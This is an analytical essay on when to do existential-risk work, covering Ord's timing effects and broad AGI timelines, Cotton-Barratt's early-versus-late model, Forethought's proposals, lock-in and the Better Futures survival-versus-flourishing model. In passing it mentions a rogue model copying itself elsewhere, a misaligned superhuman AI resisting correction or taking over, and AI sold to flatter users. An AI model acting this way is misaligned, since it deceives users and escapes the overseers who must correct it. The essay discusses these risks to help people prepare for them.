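Experience with one danger can also help with another. Ord recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half on the runway, where spy planes could see the pieces. He suggests that rivals in AI could similarly destroy matching amounts of computing capacity. The example shows that people who work on a verification problem for years may find solutions that aren't obvious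 at first. It doesn't show that inspectors could verify a deal on AI, because chips are easier to hide than bombers.

### Speeding up protective tools

Some defences against non-AI dangers could themselves come from AI. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, proposes that people worried about existential risk should deliberately speed up the AI applications that reduce it. It groups the most promising ones by what they would do:

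- Help people see trouble coming, for example through AI forecasting and fact-checking.
- Help rivals agree, for example through automated negotiation and systems that check compliance with a treaty.
- Deal with a particular danger, for example by automating alignment research, improving information security or screening orders for the ingredients of a dangerous virus.

Several of these would help against more than one danger. Better information security would stop thieves from taking powerful models and make it harder for a rogue model to copy itself elsewhere. Early detection of new diseases works against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. AI that improves harvests could also lower existential risk indirectly, if hunger makes war more likely and war makes existential catastrophe more likely, but Forethought doubts that such indirect routes are among the best.

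Companies will build most useful applications eventually, so the most anyone can do is bring them forward. That may mean only weeks or months for products that already attract investors, but it could mean years for tools with few paying customers. Even a few months can matter when AI improves quickly. Suppose a new kind of attack becomes possible in 24 months, the market would supply the defence in 30, and the world faces an extra risk of 1% a year in between. The six-month gap adds half a percentage point of risk. Bringing the defence forward by four months cuts that to about 0.17 points. If the defence would have come before the attack anyway, speeding it up achieves much less.

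People can speed up a useful tool's development by collecting the specialised data it needs, writing tests that developers can use to improve it, persuading companies to give it computing power, or making it easier to use and trust. A single organisation can do most of this without anyone's permission, whereas slowing down a dangerous application often requires agreement among competitors. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* treats the plan as a specialised kind of differential technological development, the policy that McAleese favoured. It prefers accelerations that bring benefits soon, since the near future is easier to predict, or general investments, such as good datasets, that would stay useful if the way AI works changed.

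Forethought suggested that about 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this, and that the share could reasonably pass half later on. The percentage is a judgement with no calculation behind it. Forethought also acknowledges that some tools could do harm. Coordination tools could help a small clique take and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could lead to a race to make credible threats, or let humanity bind itself to a choice before it was wise enough to choose well. Disease detection and information security look like safer places to start.

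### Five effects of timing

People also have to decide what work to do now and what to leave for later. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) describes five effects that make the value of an hour's work depend on when someone does it.

One reason to work later is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that another danger was greater, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done closer to when the danger arrives.

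The other four effects are reasons to work sooner. Course setting means checking whether an effort is heading in the right direction and correcting it if not. If a movement is training specialists for one danger when it needs people with general skills, it trains more of the wrong people each year until it notices. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as a university degree, which is worth more at the start of a career because there are more years left to use it. It also includes making an organisation more efficient or less likely to collapse.

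Growth means using work now to make more work possible later. Money invested at a few percent a year buys twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early could produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

Work has serial depth when its stages must be done in order. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, even with more workers. If research on a danger has many such stages, it must start early. Ord was least sure of this effect, since the business examples he knew suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

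He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific dangers for later decades. The advice relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers, which left 25 to 35 years to prepare.

The decade ended in 2024. By March 2026, Ord's own median date was 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. This threshold differs from the survey's and may be reached somewhat before superhuman AI arrives. The essay's schedule implies that it is time to shift towards direct research. Nearsightedness is also a weaker objection than it was in 2014, when today's leading kind of model did not exist. Researchers can now run experiments on working systems, though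 if superhuman AI arrives late, it could still come from a design nobody has thought of.

A shorter timeline also leaves less time for the benefits of recruiting to grow. According to Forethought's 2026 note, the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If the value of an hour of recruiting grew at the same rate, it would be worth 3 to 15 hours after 12 years, but only 1.6 to 3 hours after five. A hundredfold return would take 21 to 48 years. An unusually good recruiter could do much better than the community average, but for most people the case for recruiting first is weaker than it was in 2014.

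Readers of the copy that the Global Priorities Project posted to the EA Forum gave other reasons for doing some research early. They argued that a movement needs something to gather around, and that interesting research is better than talk about research at attracting people who want to do it. Researchers also learn things from trying that they couldn't have worked out in advance, and a movement that spends years building its strength might disband before using it. Ord had already allowed for some of this. He thought early research could earn academic respect and help people choose a direction, and he valued it mainly for those side effects.

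### The case for preparing for an early date

Cotton-Barratt gave a reason for early research that doesn't depend on side effects. If AI arrives early, few people will have worked on making it safe, and only those active now can help. One more person would add little if it arrives late, because many others will have had time to work on the problem. The early case may therefore deserve more effort than its probability alone would justify. In a postscript to the 2014 essay, Ord accepted this as an additional and potentially major reason for direct work.

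Cotton-Barratt put the comparison into a formula. Let *p* be the probability of a case, *n* how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* the total resources it will receive before arrival. The value of an extra unit of work aimed at the early case, relative to the late one, is

$$\frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{early}}}{n_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{late}}}{r_{\text{early}}}$$

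Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates to compare work on two cases, AI arriving early (within 20 years of 2015) and AI arriving late (in the 50 years after that). Their median answers were 0.22 for the likelihood of the early case relative to the late one, and 1.5 and 10 for the other two factors. Multiplying the three makes work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable, even though the researchers thought the late case more than four times as likely.

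A second model led to the opposite conclusion. It assumed that effort on each case grows exponentially, so raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done, not on the final total. The researchers thought the late case had received about three times as much work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, a modest advantage for the late case.

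Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and saw the numbers as a weak reason to do more for the early case. The numbers are weak evidence because individual estimates of the resource ratio ran from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, that range gives answers from 0.46 to 9.9 in the first model. The probabilities have also changed since then. Ord's median of 2038 puts the chance of arrival by 2035 much closer to even.

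One reader of Ord's essay objected that someone who does the easy work early leaves only harder work for others, so the advantage cancels out. This is right if the others have time to do that work. If AI arrives before they start, the early work keeps its full value, because there are no later workers whose contribution it could reduce.

### Planning across early and late dates

In *Broad Timelines*, published on 19 March 2026, Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of possible dates instead of choosing between early and late ones. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He chose such a wide range because well-informed experts disagree, nobody can confidently say which of them is right, and the experts themselves are less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, is known for expecting AI early. His median for AI as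 good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050.

Ord warns against using this uncertainty as an excuse, and wants governments to do much more to prepare for early arrival. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't assume it won't erupt just because the experts find that credible too. Governments also can't wait until the date becomes clear, because by then only crude, hurried responses would be left.

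Ord advises people who already work on AI risk to reconsider slow projects. A book takes about five years to be written, published and acted on by readers. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces a book's expected value by only 20%. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he allows that a five-year project might lose as much as 50%, which is still a small loss if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. Few projects have that advantage, but some do, such as building the field of AI governance, which hardly existed when Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier and now has hundreds of practitioners.

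A later date also makes plans tailored to the details of 2026 less valuable, because the leading companies, the main technology and the American government may all have changed by 2035. The dangers can change too. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, an EA Forum post, notes that if climate change had very large impacts within a decade, the cause would probably be some unforeseen feedback, not the slow accumulation of emissions. Preparing for the next ten years would therefore require studying different things than preparing for the next fifty.

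The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Broad Timelines*, accepts that AI could arrive at a wide range of dates but thinks most people should concentrate on early arrival. He puts the chance that AI research and development becomes fully automated within five years at about 50%. He also thinks people have more chances to make a difference if AI arrives early, because fewer people are working on that scenario, it is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that looks like the present one. In his experience, work aimed at early arrival stays fairly useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival transfers less well, since a movement that will mature in 2040 can't help make AI safe in 2029.

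At Greenblatt's odds, a five-year project loses half its expected value instead of a fifth. That loss alone wouldn't rule out a project with three times the impact of the quick alternative. Greenblatt's case depends more on how much extra good people can do if superhuman AI arrives early. Ord agrees that direct work is more valuable now because it is neglected, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option would take 5 to 10 years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for these considerations.

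In a 2026 Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor argue that which work should come first depends on what a person has to offer. They compare how good the future would be if AI research were fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045 and humans kept control. They estimate that the 2035 future would be 29% to 54% more valuable than the 2027 one, mainly because a slower transition makes it harder for a few people to seize power. Preventing an AI takeover in 2027 is therefore worth somewhat less than preventing one in 2035, so work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk by up to one and a half times as much to be equally valuable.

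They think researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately probably meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027, and funders might later be able to hire AI systems to do almost any amount of safety research. They admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have reversed the estimates of value. The difference between researchers and funders is more convincing because it depends on how quickly each can act.

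### Weighing a quick project against a slow one

The following example uses Ord's probabilities and invented values for two projects, each of which would occupy the same team for five years. The quick project tests existing AI systems for dangerous behaviour and produces useful results from the first months. The slow one trains researchers in a new field and achieves nothing until the five years are over.

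| Transformative AI arrives | Probability | Value of quick project | Value of slow project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| In 5 to 12 years | 30% | 4 | 5 |
| After 12 years | 50% | 2 | 8 |

The quick project is worth most if AI arrives early, when few others have done similar work. Its expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.2. The slow project's is 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 5.5, so it is the better choice even though it has a one in five chance of achieving nothing. If the chance of arrival within five years rises to 50%, and the two later rows shrink in proportion, the quick project becomes the better choice, with an expected value of 6.4 against 3.4. The two projects have equal expected value when that chance is about 29%. Ord and Greenblatt could therefore agree on every value in the last two columns and still choose different projects.

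The answer can change again if the team will still be there in five years. Suppose it does the quick project first and then, if AI hasn't arrived, the slow one. The slow project would finish in year 10 and, for simplicity, count only in the last row. The total is 4.2 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.2. In the opposite order, the slow project contributes its full 5.5 and the quick one adds 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.2, for a total of 7.7. So the quick project should come first even though the slow one is better on its own, because if AI arrives early, the team can't go back and do the quick work.

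That result assumes the slow project loses nothing in the last row by starting five years late. If the delay cut its value there from 8 to below 7, for example because a field founded in 2026 would have five more years to grow, the slow project should come first. Forethought argues more generally that only some of the work for late dates can wait without loss.

It makes sense for a community to work on both short and long projects, because the tenth team to test existing systems will probably achieve less than the first. Ord says in the interview that he would rather people specialise than have each person hedge. Someone well placed at an AI company can focus on the next two years, while someone with a rare chance to rise in government over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

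### Does urgency distort judgement?

It may well do so, but most of the evidence is anecdotal. *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (Salamon, 2022) described people who put parts of their normal lives on hold because they regarded AI as an emergency. Its first principle, in the text published by the LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022), is that the right changes depend on how long the emergency will last. A person can skip sleep during a flood, but not throughout a problem that lasts twelve years.

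Ord cites himself as an example of someone neglecting slow work. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, but readers have since told him that the book led them to work on these risks. After it was published, he decided there was no time to write another, and he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. This is one person's experience with a book that did unusually well, and people whose five-year projects failed have less reason to write about them.

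He also suspects that the AI safety community as a whole puts too little into projects that take five years or more. He bases this on how often he hears calls for quick work, and says he doesn't know the full range of work under way. Another commenter on *Broad Timelines* thinks the community is preparing badly for superhuman AI to arrive early. They see too little effort to delay AI, and a good deal of research on problems other than alignment by people who don't consider how to solve those problems if AI arrives soon. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how much effort goes towards each range of possible arrival dates, which would help to settle the disagreement.

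The fear of looking foolish could bias people either way, though neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt had measured its effect. Ord thinks it drives people towards quick projects, because AI could make years of work obsolete. Cotton-Barratt expected it to put people off preparing for early arrival, because twenty years spent on a danger that never came would look like a waste. In both cases people are minimising regret instead of choosing what is likely to do the most good. Cotton-Barratt also thought early scenarios might attract people because they feel close and concrete, but guessed that on balance the fear of looking silly was stronger.

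The claim that urgency encourages racing has better support, from Binder's model of a threatened government and from President Trump's refusal of a slowdown. But both are evidence for the effect of rivalry more than for the effect of believing that time is short. Two rivals who thought AI was thirty years away might also race, though less frantically. The pre-emptive strike that Ord fears is a reasonable inference from how nuclear deterrence works, but it is still a conjecture.

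Premature commitment is the hardest of these errors to check, because the consequences take years to appear. Ord's example is the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. According to Ord, officials knew when they drafted the limits that they would encourage China to build its own chip industry, but they were thinking about AI arriving early. If AI comes in 2035, China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips. The limits were a gamble, and whether they were a mistake depends on when AI arrives, which nobody knows. MacAskill and Taylor also guess that people are more likely to settle hastily on slightly wrong values for AI if it arrives early.

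People who publicly commit to a date take a similar but smaller gamble. Many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, as a firm prediction, though it was meant to illustrate one early possibility. Ord expects critics to call the whole concern discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully. If that happens, the people who gave the warnings will have less influence when superhuman AI does arrive.

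The reply is that moving slowly can also lead to permanent mistakes. People who prepare for early arrival and turn out to be wrong lose some years but can still switch to longer projects, while people who prepare only for 2045 cannot start over if AI arrives in 2029. Waiting for better information carries the same risk, because the best information may come too late to use. Deliberation also takes time away from slow projects, which need it most. A treaty that takes eight years to negotiate will be finished a year late if negotiations start a year late, however carefully people spent that year thinking.

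## What can be left until after superhuman AI arrives?

Most open questions in science and philosophy can wait, because superhuman AI would probably answer them faster and better than people can now. The work of making the first superhuman AI safe has to be done before it arrives, and so do some decisions about who will control it. The quality of the future as a whole is the hardest case. People could leave that to successors with better advice, but only if those successors are free to change course and want to.

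### Philosophy with a deadline

The last chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and that he didn't do it. Bostrom regards a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one, so its value is the value of having the answer sooner. Haggstrom (2014) explains in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* that Bostrom isn't claiming the winners' theorems are worthless. If a mathematician proves a conjecture in 2030 that an AI would otherwise have proved in 2045, the world gains 15 years of knowing the proof, or only one year if a rival would have proved it in 2031.

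A fifteen-year delay matters a great deal for a cancer drug, but much less for most questions in pure mathematics or metaphysics. Under the heading "philosophy with a deadline", Bostrom suggests that some of the best thinkers should leave those questions to more competent successors and work on making sure they will exist. Some of the problems in making superhuman AI safe, such as what it should aim for, are philosophical and need an answer before it arrives.

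If the future is long, the advice holds even for someone who cares only about mathematics. Suppose civilisation would last another million years after a safe transition, and a failed transition would leave nobody to know any theorems. Having one proof 15 years earlier is then worth as much as raising the chance of a safe transition by 0.0015 percentage points (15 divided by a million). That is still a large effect for one person to have, since a thousand people who each achieved it would raise the chance by 1.5 points. But a safe transition would also make possible every other theorem that later minds might prove.

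Bostrom aims the advice only at some of the best minds, and thinks it is probably very good that some people follow their curiosity wherever it leads.

Haggstrom considers the objection that mathematics is valuable because ordinary humans work it out. He finds this arbitrary, and a poor argument to put to taxpayers, since hardly anyone except mathematicians enjoys the proofs. One of his readers disagreed, saying mathematics exists for human understanding and theorems are a by-product. If so, waiting loses the understanding that people alive now would have gained, although later people could still gain theirs.

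Another reader doubted that anyone can tell when the world will need a result. For example, a theorem that Fermat stated in the seventeenth century became useful for encryption more than three hundred years later. This example partly supports Bostrom, because mathematicians could have found the theorem much later without harming anyone. The doubt matters more for mathematics close to AI safety, where a result that looks purely theoretical might be needed before superhuman AI arrives.

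Haggstrom also found a puzzle in Bostrom's way of valuing discoveries. Two teams announced proofs of the same result, Parisi's conjecture, on the same day. If either team had done nothing, the world would have had the proof just as soon, so each team's work seems to be worth nothing. Yet together they may have brought the proof forward by, say, ten years. The puzzle mostly disappears if we ask what each team could expect to contribute beforehand. If each had an independent 50% chance of success, adding the second team raised the chance of an early proof from 50% to 75%, which brings the proof forward by another two and a half years on average.

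Work can also be done too early, which was one of Ord's reasons for leaving some research until later. *Superintelligence 29*, the final set of notes from the reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. A reader replied that everyone would see a crowded Mars coming, whereas the moment when safety research becomes possible may be hard to recognise and may come too late. The reply has held up better than Ng's comparison, because he thought the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away and AI companies already have to contain their own systems.

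Besides alignment, Bostrom recommended urgent work on strategic analysis, especially the search for ideas that could reverse a plan, and on building up a capable group of people and donors who could act on those ideas. Both have to be done before superhuman AI arrives, because their purpose is to help people prepare for it.

### A test for what can wait

People can safely leave a problem until after arrival if it will still be open then, if someone able to solve it will want to, and if the solution will still be usable. Four examples give very different results:

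| Problem | Still open after arrival? | Will anyone able to solve it want to? | Will the solution be usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematical conjecture | Yes, unless someone has already proved it | Probably, because it would cost little | Yes |
| Aligning the first superhuman AI | No, its aims are already in place | A misaligned AI probably won't | Not if the AI can resist correction |
| Dividing political power | Perhaps not | The people who hold it may refuse | Only if someone can enforce it |
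| Dividing resources in space | Yes, until someone claims them | The leaders in the race may refuse | Not easily for places already settled |

Only part of the alignment problem has to be solved before superhuman AI arrives. If the first superhuman AI is aligned, it can help people align its successors, so the method used to align it doesn't have to work for every later AI. People can also wait to decide what society should eventually aim for, provided that the first AI doesn't settle the question permanently.

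The test also helps in estimating how much early work adds. Let *p* be the chance that people or AIs will solve a problem after arrival if nobody solves it before, and *q* the chance that work done now will solve it. Working now raises the overall chance of a solution by

$$q(1-p)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 99% for the conjecture. For the division of power, suppose there is a 70% chance that the question stays open, a 50% chance that those able to settle it fairly then want to, and a 60% chance that their solution is usable. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 21%. Early work with a 10% chance of success then adds 7.9 percentage points for the division of power but only 0.1 for the conjecture. A problem that people are bad at solving may therefore still deserve early work.

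### Decisions that come too soon for AI to help

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a more detailed account of what can wait. It argues against the common belief that everything depends on alignment. According to this belief, misaligned superhuman AI would take over and nothing else would matter, while aligned superhuman AI would solve all the remaining problems.

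MacAskill and Moorhouse begin with an estimate that the total research effort of AI systems was growing about 25-fold a year, compared with roughly 4% for human researchers. Once AI research effort matches that of humans, they expect a century of technological progress to fit into less than a decade. Human institutions wouldn't speed up nearly as much. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through the twentieth century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

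They agree that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon transform drug discovery. They also see little point in most people preparing now for advanced nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes human preferences, because both will probably come late. They still think a few people should develop expertise in these areas.

Other challenges arise before AI is good enough to solve them. AI might spread persuasive falsehoods before it can help society deal with them, or help someone design a weapon before it can design the defence. A small group might also use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because AI can seize power more easily with help from people who already have power. Superhuman AI built later couldn't easily restore the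 balance of power, since that group would control it.

Some opportunities close before superhuman AI can help, even if the challenge comes later. Governments are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules may affect how many they build later. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, so an election or appointment today may decide who is in charge when superhuman AI arrives.

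An agreement to share power is easiest to reach before anyone knows who will end up with it. Suppose the United States thinks it has an 80% chance of winning the race to superhuman AI, and China thinks its own chance is 20%. They could agree in advance to divide the world's resources 80 to 20 whoever wins. If the value of resources to a country is proportional to the square root of its share, a guaranteed 20% is worth about 45% as much to China as having everything, while a 20% chance of having everything is worth only 20% as much. The United States gains too, because a guaranteed 80% is worth about 89% as much to it as having everything, compared with 80% for taking its chances. Once one side has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

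Someone who values the last galaxy as much as the first gets no such benefit from certainty. The deal also works only if the winner keeps it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very challenging. Settling any problem early has this weakness, because the solution does good only if it survives the arrival of superhuman AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the last major space agreement stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, but nobody could have gained great wealth or territory by breaking it during that time.

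Resources in space would be worth much more after superhuman AI arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could reach about ten billion galaxies, and that sending a one-kilogram probe towards each at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the sun puts out in a minute. They also think settled star systems would be easy to defend, so the first division of them might last indefinitely. They suggest an agreement, at least a temporary one, that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the solar system without wide approval. This would let people decide who gets what later, when they have better advice.

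### How early decisions could become permanent

Waiting is safe only if later generations can still change what earlier ones did, and lock-in would prevent that. Dictators today need soldiers and officials who might desert them, but loyal AI systems could replace both. Human supporters also die and raise children with different opinions, but a regime could copy its AI systems' values exactly. If such a regime ruled the whole world, it would also have no foreign rivals to defeat it.

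*Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay by MacAskill for Forethought, adds several other developments that could fix the course of the future, including the first people who never die of old age, the large-scale design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to make lasting changes to their own characters. In a forum post introducing the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* better, MacAskill writes that he isn't very confident these things will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to make work on steering them very valuable.

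The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he writes that even a power that dominated Earth for a very long time would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its rule wouldn't last forever. But a billion years under a bad regime would still be an immense loss. Hanson's more serious objection is that MacAskill wants civilisation to have enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. A body with enough power to prevent lock-in might use it to lock in its own values.

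An agreement that expires unless countries renew it would reduce this danger, though whoever enforces it might still refuse to give up power. A ban on sending probes to other stars also carries less risk than a world government, because it requires much less power over people's lives.

### Surviving and flourishing

The same question applies to the future as a whole. People could concentrate on survival now and improve the future later, or try to improve it now. MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, that working on survival and working to improve the future have roughly similar priority.

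Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out the model behind this. Let *S*, for surviving, be the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Let *F*, for flourishing, be the average value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. Then

$$\text{expected value} = S \times F$$

MacAskill's example has an *S* of 80% and an *F* of 10%, for an expected value of 8%. These changes would improve it:

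| Change | *S* | *F* | Expected value | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 8% | – |
| Certain survival | 100% | 10% | 10% | a quarter |
| Slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | a quarter |
| Twice as good a future | 80% | 20% | 16% | double |
| Best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 80% | tenfold |

Certain survival adds 2 percentage points to the expected value, and the best feasible future adds 72. As MacAskill (2025) puts it in *Introducing Better Futures*, the second problem is 36 times as large as the first. In general, the ratio is

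$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)}$$

The two problems are equally large when *S* equals *F*, and survival is the larger one when *S* is lower. Someone who expects superhuman AI to kill nearly everyone should therefore put survival first, and MacAskill agrees that his argument doesn't apply to people who think the risk is very high.

Much depends on whether *F* is as low as 10%. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of the future may be a product of many factors, such as how well society treats digital minds and how it uses resources in space. If there were ten factors and society achieved 80% on each, the product would be about 11%. If value were the average of the ten, it would be 80%, and with an *S* of 80% the two problems would be equally large. Nobody has a good way to tell whether multiplying or averaging is closer to the truth, and that choice changes the answer more than where extinction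 risk falls between 1% and 20%.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique on the EA Forum, notes that multiplying the factors that determine the future's value can make flourishing look astronomically more important than survival. With 200 factors at 80% each, the future would have less than a billionth of a billionth of its possible value. The critique argues that MacAskill understates this implication. But a model is also a weak basis for setting priorities if its results become this extreme when someone lists more factors.

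The critique's main objection is that factors between zero and one can't represent futures worse than nothing, such as one full of suffering. An average of 10% could come from a 60% chance of a future worth 40% and a 40% chance of one worth −35%. Preventing the bad futures, even if nothing replaced them, would then raise *F* from 10% to 24% without making any good future better. MacAskill says he isn't opposed to such work in the series and that this work might even be the top priority, but he concentrates on improving good futures.

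### Should survival still come first?

Timing is the only reason to give survival special priority. Extinction is permanent, while survivors can correct a disappointing society later if nothing has locked it in. The fact that nobody can improve the future unless someone survives is not a separate reason, because the model already includes it by making the product zero when *S* is zero.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that if existential risk is especially high in the coming years, people should reduce it first. The reply accepted the basic point, but only if other people will take up the less urgent work later, and called the case for leaving things until later "generally overstated".

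Another reader, commenting on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, objected that surviving this century isn't enough, because humanity also needs lasting safety. MacAskill replied that high risk in later centuries lowers the value of work on survival and work on flourishing equally, so it doesn't change the comparison. That is right for work that doesn't affect later risk. But his reply doesn't settle whether superhuman AI would lower that risk, and work that made it more likely to do so could be better than either kind.

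MacAskill also argues that survival is less neglected, because people badly want to live. He estimates that Americans would together pay over a trillion dollars to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone. Few would pay anything to prevent a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. But people who want to survive may still fail to cooperate. One commenter pointed out that a company may take a risk it would rather nobody took, because it expects a rival to take it anyway.

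The worlds that survival work saves may also be worse than average. If humanity only just avoids a catastrophe, its institutions were probably working badly, and its later choices may be poor too. In MacAskill's example, if such worlds achieved only 5% of the attainable value, guaranteeing survival would add one percentage point instead of two. A commenter replied that competition between companies and countries makes AI more dangerous but has also produced much of human progress, so a world that only just survives might do very well. MacAskill said he was torn about how much competition a good future needs.

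The strongest objection, in his own view, is that work on flourishing may achieve less. In his example, lowering the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19% adds 0.1 percentage points to the expected value. Raising *F* from 10% to 10.125% adds the same, so work on flourishing breaks even if it raises *F* by an eighth as many percentage points as other work lowers the risk. But it would be very hard to tell whether anyone had raised *F* by that much, or had lowered it. One commenter gave the example of legal rights for digital minds, which could protect them from abuse but could also leave humans outnumbered and powerless. Nobody can measure the overall risk of extinction well either, but researchers can at least check whether a vaccine works or whether an AI resists a particular attack.

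Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) acknowledges that the case "stands or falls" with its concrete proposals, and that nobody has examined these in depth. MacAskill replies that AI safety also looked hopeless a decade ago and became more manageable because people worked on it. A newsletter reader asked whether that work had made the world any safer. The question is fair, because more researchers and better tests don't necessarily mean less risk.

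### Will anyone ask for better advice?

Aligned AI could help people improve their values, which may be the best reason to put survival first. It could find errors in moral arguments, predict the effects of laws, and explain to opposing groups what they have misunderstood about each other. If people used it that way, *F* would rise after superhuman AI arrived, even if no one worked on raising it now.

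But they would have to want that help. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already listen to impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. A ruler could ask superhuman AI how to stay in power without asking whether he should. Companies might also sell AI that flatters its users, because users like flattery. Even an AI perfectly aligned with the people it served could leave their worst opinions unchanged.

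Suppose *F* would be 10% if those in power ignored good advice and 60% if they sought and followed it. With a 20% chance that they follow it, the average *F* is 20%. Raising that chance to 30% lifts the average to 25%, and with an *S* of 80% the expected value goes from 16% to 20%. In this example, making leaders ten percentage points more likely to take good advice is worth as much as removing the risk of catastrophe, which would also raise the expected value to 20%.

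If the chance that they would listen were already 90%, *F* would be 55%. Raising that chance by ten points would still add four percentage points to the expected value, but making survival certain would add eleven. People who trust future leaders to use AI well therefore have good reason to concentrate on survival. Those who distrust them have good reason to start work earlier on who those leaders will be and what limits they will face.

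Some of this early work is fairly ordinary. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose training civil servants to use AI and removing procurement rules that keep good systems out of government. They also want developers to decide in advance how an AI should behave in a crisis, for example if a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution. An AI that refused to help anyone seize power would protect later generations' ability to choose, even if nobody yet knew what they should choose.

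MacAskill has a similar aim for the future as a whole. He thinks people today have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so rather than committing to one, he recommends aiming for "viatopia", a condition from which society can find its way to a very good future. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, people with different moral views could thrive, and society would make its major decisions thoughtfully while many options were still open. This approach leaves the hardest moral questions until after superhuman AI arrives, and is meant to ensure that people can and will return to them.

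The line between survival and flourishing also depends on how one defines survival. MacAskill counts a takeover by AI that creates nothing of value as a failure to survive, even if some humans live through it. In a forum debate, *Discussion Thread* (2025), Cotton-Barratt instead thought AI risk was almost all about the value of futures in which "we" survive, where "we" could include AI successors after every human had died. On his definition, most alignment research is work on flourishing.

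Cotton-Barratt added that much work affects both the chance of survival and the value of the future. An international agreement that stopped any small group from using AI to seize power might also reduce the pressure to race. If it raised survival from 80% to 82% and the value of the future from 10% to 11%, the expected value would grow by about 13%. To do as much good, a project that only reduced the risk of catastrophe would have to cut it by more than half, from 20% to under 10%.
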